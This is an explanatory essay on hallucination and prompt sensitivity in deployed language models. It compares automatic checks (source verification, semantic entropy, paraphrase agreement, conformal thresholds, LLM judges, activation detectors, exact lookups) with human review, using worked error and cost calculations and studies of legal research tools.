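Records from deployed systems contain far less about prompt sensitivity than about hallucination. An invented citation is visible in a single document, but to see that wording changed an answer, someone has to compare responses to two versions of the same request, and most people ask only once. Court decisions seldom quote the prompt, and few companies publish their logs.

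The EBU and BBC researchers' companion toolkit lists inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording among the ways assistants go wrong on news questions, along with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. This shows that journalists noticed the fault in products that people use, but it does not show how often rewording a question would have changed the answer.

The Munich judgment is one of the few records to include the search terms. The publisher had searched for its own name with the word "scam", and the overview's answer was "Yes". The word may have made the accusation more likely, much as leading questions made models accept false claims in Giskard's tests. But the judgment doesn't describe a comparison search with neutral terms, and the text differed between the two dates in January, so the effect of the word can't be separated from ordinary variation.

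An operator with its own logs could separate them by rerunning a random sample of its customers' past requests several times each, both unchanged and reworded.

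## Tests of automatic checks for unattended use

When nobody reads an output before it takes effect, an automatic check can block it, let it through or send it to a person. Checks that look for signs of uncertainty tend to miss falsehoods that the model repeats every time, and checks against a database miss whatever it doesn't cover.

### Missed errors and false alarms

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 2% of them wrong, and a check catches 80% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct outputs. Of the 200 errors, the check flags 160 and misses 40. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 correct outputs, so reviewers receive 650 outputs, about a quarter of them wrong. The other 9,350 take effect without review, and about 0.43% of them are wrong.

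If N outputs have an error rate e, and a check catches a share c of the errors and flags a share f of the correct outputs, the check misses N·e·(1 − c) errors and sends N·(e·c + (1 − e)·f) outputs to reviewers. When errors are rare, most of the outputs sent to reviewers are false alarms. At an error rate of 0.2%, the same check would still flag 515 outputs, of which only 16 would be wrong.

Adding another check helps only if it catches errors the others miss. Out of 200 errors, two checks that each catch 80% would together miss 8 if they failed independently, but if they missed the same errors, they would miss 40, as many as one check alone.

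Most studies use AUROC to measure how well a check separates wrong answers from right ones. A check as good as the one in this example would normally have an AUROC of about 0.88 or higher, which few of the checks below reach.

### Retrieval and source checking

Retrieval software searches documents for passages related to the request and adds them to the prompt, so the model has more than its memory to work from. The model writes an answer that cites these passages. A source check then splits the answer into claims and compares each one with the cited passage. The system can delete unsupported claims or withhold the answer. However, the search can return the wrong passage, or the model can misread a relevant one.

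Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three legal research tools that use retrieval. LexisNexis had advertised one of them as providing "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The team registered more than 200 questions in advance, ran them in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was incorrect or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. The last column below is calculated from the others.

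| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete or refused | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Many of the errors concerned real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as support for the opposite of what the court had held. The tool's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each one had more chances to contain an error.

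These rates are out of date because both companies have since released new products, Protégé and CoCounsel, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. One of them, Alexi, scored 80% for accuracy against 71% for the lawyers, according to a press release on Business Wire. But the test left out the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes, so it doesn't show whether the LexisNexis and Westlaw tools have improved. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of such evaluations, found that they appear slowly and measure different tasks.

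A language model can also check sources. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors and had an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of flags that are correct. If both published figures come from the same counts, about 41% of GPT-5's flags were correct. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt. All five models struggled with subtle errors.

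A much smaller model can be enough to check claims when the right passage is supplied. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, compared language models with entailment models, which estimate whether one text implies another. On biographies with the matching Wikipedia page supplied, an entailment model with 184 million parameters scored claims as well as the language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Neither kind of model will detect errors in the page itself.

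### Agreement between repeated answers

Some checks need no source, such as SelfCheckGPT (2023), which samples several answers to the same prompt and looks for sentences in one that the others contradict. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the idea is that a model answers more consistently about things it has learned. The two-sample check in the open-rubric experiment relied on the same idea.

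Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested in *Nature* in 2024, compares meanings instead of wording. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets it out, the program samples K answers and groups any that imply each other. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" go into one group. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

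H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

The entropy H is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning, 0.61 when they split seven to three between two meanings, and 2.30 when all ten meanings differ. The system withholds answers when H is high. This requires generating extra samples, and it doesn't catch a falsehood that the model gives all ten times, because H is then also 0.

How often a hallucination repeats identically across samples depends on which errors researchers count. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of the hallucinations of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B were identical in all ten samples. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted only errors whose tokens a tuned model gave an average probability of at least 95%, and found that 68.4% of them recurred identically. The two results are compatible because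 confident errors are the most likely to repeat.

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on pretrained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only 0.51, close to chance, on their instruction-tuned versions. Five defences, including repeated sampling, removed at most about 8% of the confident errors when required to keep at least 97% of the right answers. The check in the worked example catches 80% at a similar false-alarm rate.

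In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) compared three kinds of check. They mostly did worse on GPT-4o's answers than on those of the smaller Llama 3 8B. The table shows the AUROC of the best method of each kind. The agreement methods used five samples, and the token methods used the probabilities of the words in the answer. PopQA contains questions about people and things of varying fame, HaluEval contains questions meant to provoke hallucinations, and the SelfAware questions used here have no answer.

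| Questions | Llama 3 8B: agreement | Llama 3 8B: token probability | Llama 3 8B: judge | GPT-4o: agreement | GPT-4o: token probability | GPT-4o: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| PopQA | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| SelfAware | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

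Chauhan picked the best method of each kind after seeing the results, so the figures slightly overstate performance. On SelfAware, where about nine in ten responses were confident fabrications, every kind of check performed close to chance. Chauhan concludes that a system should decline such questions before trying to score the answers.

### Agreement across paraphrases

An operator can also reword the question before asking it again. If two wordings with the same meaning produce contradictory answers, at least one answer must be wrong. If the answers agree, they may be right, or the model may have learned a falsehood that it repeats under every wording.

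Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and that 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Then about 92% of the stable answers are right (0.72/(0.72 + 0.06)). That is an improvement on 80%, but more paraphrases can't remove the errors that never change. *HACK* (2025) found that the errors a model makes with high certainty are also the most likely to recur under a different prompt.

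In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B persist when the question is reworded. They took factual questions that the models had answered wrongly and varied the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. For 62% of the questions, at least one variation produced the right answer, and for 36% every variation produced a wrong one. About ten paraphrases were enough to sort most errors reliably. But even when some variations produced the right answer, typically only 13% to 17% of them did, so a majority vote would usually have kept the error.

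The 36% is not the share of errors that a paraphrase check would miss, because the check would flag answers that are wrong in a different way each time. Supplying outside knowledge corrected about 20% of these persistent errors, while other methods corrected almost none.

When Kim and colleagues added an instruction telling the models they could say "I don't know", the persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, because in most cases the model now expressed doubt in at least one variation. An operator could run one such variation as a check that takes little extra compute. Before relying on it, they would need to measure how often the instruction also makes the model express doubt about correct answers.

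*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combined several of these signals in a program that averaged the agreement between three samples, the similarity of answers to a reworded question, and the overlap between the answer's words and the supplied text. The program blocked answers with a low average. On ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other, it let GPT-4o answer seven. The model had picked one source and kept to it, so its answers were consistent and used the source's words. Instructing GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped it from answering any of the ten, but also made it decline one of ten answerable questions. The test was small and its models are old, but it shows how several signals can fail together.

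### Confidence thresholds with an error guarantee

A system can also abstain whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested this with prompts alone on 11 models, including GPT-5.5. The model lists the information it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if the average is high enough. With a threshold of 0.9 on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 86.9% to about 78.6%. The method is therefore worth using only if an error does at least twice as much harm as a right answer does good. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the share of questions answered only from 94.5% to 93.7%, so Şenol treats the threshold as a setting to tune rather than as a probability.

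Huang and colleagues found that high token probabilities were a less reliable sign of a correct answer in tuned models than in pretrained ones. Among answers given with at least 95% probability, 3% to 4% were wrong for the pretrained models and 11% to 26% were wrong for the tuned versions.

Conformal methods avoid taking the model's confidence at face value. They choose the threshold from past requests with checked answers. Chen and colleagues describe a version that works claim by claim:

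1. Software splits each past answer into claims and gives each claim a score for how well the evidence supports it.
2. For each past answer, it finds the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true.
3. It sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error level that the operator will tolerate.
4. In use, it deletes every claim that doesn't score above the chosen threshold. If an answer consists of a single claim, deleting it amounts to abstaining.

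With 99 past answers and α = 10%, the software picks the 90th-lowest threshold. If a new request is of the same kind as the old ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. The chosen threshold therefore has a 90% chance of being high enough to remove every false claim. This guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores raise the threshold, so the filter also deletes many true claims. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 past answers, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999. With fewer, the software must delete every claim to maintain the guarantee.

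The guarantee counts an empty answer as correct. With α = 10%, up to about 100 of 1,000 answers may contain a false claim. If the filter empties 600 of the 1,000, as many as a quarter of the remaining 400 may contain one. Chen and colleagues found that at strict levels the filter often left little or nothing useful.

The guarantee also fails if new requests differ from the old ones. When the team set the threshold with claims from GPT-4 and then applied it to other models, the share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the calibration data at the same rate brought the share back to the target, but many more outputs were empty.

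### LLM judges

A judge can catch a falsehood that the answering model repeats every time, provided the judge does not make the same mistake. Chauhan recommends a judge from a different developer because models trained on similar text may share mistakes. In the DECK results, GPT-4o was the best judge of Llama 3 8B's trivia answers, with an AUROC of 0.84. When GPT-4o answered, the best judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an AUROC of only 0.65. Shared training text could explain part of the difference, but GPT-4o may also have more factual knowledge than Llama, and a judge adds less when the answering model is already strong.

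Using one model to write an answer and then judge it is riskier still. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured whether ten frontier models applied 491 concepts the same way when generating an output as when evaluating it. Consistency varied widely among the models. In a clinical test with mistakes that physicians had validated, the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes. This is only a correlation across ten models, but it is plausible, because a model that applies the same wrong idea twice will approve its own error.

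### Detectors that read activations

Operators of open models can train a classifier on the network's internal activations. Kim and colleagues found that, among uncertainty-based methods, those that used activations were best at detecting errors that persisted through every rewording. Cheang and colleagues found that errors driven by a familiar name look like correct recall inside the network. These findings seem to conflict but may be compatible, because the persistent errors in the Kim study can include blind guesses that change with each wording, and activations reveal those well.

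Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of question. Chauhan trained one on the last layer of Llama 3 8B using trivia questions, and it had an AUROC of 0.72 on them. On unanswerable questions it scored 0.44, slightly worse than chance. A detector on the eighth layer reached 0.63, but the test included very few acceptable answers. In Mistral-7B, Huang and colleagues found that confident right and wrong answers formed in the same late layers, with no earlier sign of which were right.

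### Exact verification

Ordinary code can definitively check some properties of an output, such as whether an order number exists, whether a refund is no larger than the price paid, or whether a cited case appears in court records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for such checks from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit. A lookup would have caught the decisions ChatGPT invented in *Mata v. Avianca*, however confidently or consistently it repeated them.

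An exact check covers only the property it was written to test. Magesh and colleagues print ten examples of hallucinations from Westlaw's tool, and none involves an invented case, so a program that confirmed only that each cited case exists would have passed all ten. One describes a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that does not exist, which a search of the rules' text could catch. Most of the others misstate what a court decided, and Hicks also warns of arguments that quietly hurt the client. Similarly, code can confirm that a refund is within the limit but not that the customer's parcel arrived broken.

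Exact checks work best when the operator narrows what the model may produce. A model that must pick an order number from a list can't invent one, and a program can test a structured form more easily than a paragraph.

### How well people review outputs

Flagging the 650 outputs is a safeguard only if reviewers notice which 160 are wrong. Most of the evidence concerns outputs that no check had flagged, and it is not encouraging. The NYU Langone pilot had already raised the concern that doctors overlook mistakes in AI drafts. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal court's review that October of filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

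Reviewers may check flagged outputs more carefully because they expect a problem, but they could become less careful if most flags are false alarms. At an error rate of 0.2%, a reviewer in the worked example would read about 31 correct flagged outputs for every wrong one.

Even careful experts disagree on some labels. When Magesh and colleagues had another grader relabel 48 of the legal answers, the labels matched in 85.4% of cases. They also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it, which makes the claims most likely to be false the hardest to verify. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes pointing reviewers to omissions and unsupported claims.

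### The cost of an error

If reviewers catch 80% of the errors among the flagged outputs, 32 more errors get through and the total rises from 40 to 72. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an error costs. The table uses an assumed cost of $5 per review and excludes the cost of running the check.

| Policy for 10,000 outputs | Errors that take effect | Total cost at $10 per error | At $200 per error | At $5,000 per error |
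|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check and no review | 200 | $2,000 | $40,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Review flagged outputs, catching every error | 40 | $3,650 | $11,250 | $203,250 |
| Review flagged outputs, catching 80% | 72 | $3,970 | $17,650 | $363,250 |
| Review everything, catching every error | 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Review everything, catching 80% | 40 | $50,400 | $58,000 | $250,000 |

If reviewers catch every error, reviewing the flagged outputs is worth the cost once an error costs more than about $20, and reviewing every output is worth it above about $1,170. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, these thresholds rise to about $25 and $1,460.

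Being able to undo an action lowers the cost of an error only if someone notices the error in time. Suppose a wrong payment costs $5,000 if it stands and $20 to reverse. If the operator notices 90% of wrong payments in time, an error costs an average of 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $5,000, or $518, and reviewing only the flagged outputs is the cheapest policy. If the operator notices only half, the average is $2,510, and reviewing everything is cheaper again. Holding payments for a day can therefore be worth more than a slightly better check. An offer may be impossible to withdraw once it reaches a customer, so the check has to come before the agent sends it.

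### Re-testing after a change

Each of these figures describes one model with one prompt. A newer model isn't always better at a particular task. *Commit or Abstain?* found that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. A hosted product can also change without the customer doing anything. LLRX quotes the Stanford researchers as saying that the tools' responses, especially those of Lexis+ AI, evolved during their study.

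Re-testing requires a fixed set of real requests with known answers. The operator runs the old and new versions several times on each request, in the original wording and in paraphrases, and compares the results request by request, because an unchanged average can hide new failures. A small set with no errors is weak evidence of reliability, since even 300 correct results in a row are compatible with a 1% error rate.

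The check also needs re-testing. Chen and colleagues list a new model and different phrasing of requests among the changes that can break a conformal guarantee, so after such a change the operator has to reset the threshold using fresh answers. To estimate how many errors the check misses, someone has to read a random sample of the outputs it let through, because the flagged outputs don't include those errors. In the worked example, a sample of 1,000 such outputs would contain about four errors, too few to tell an error rate of 0.2% from one of 0.8%.
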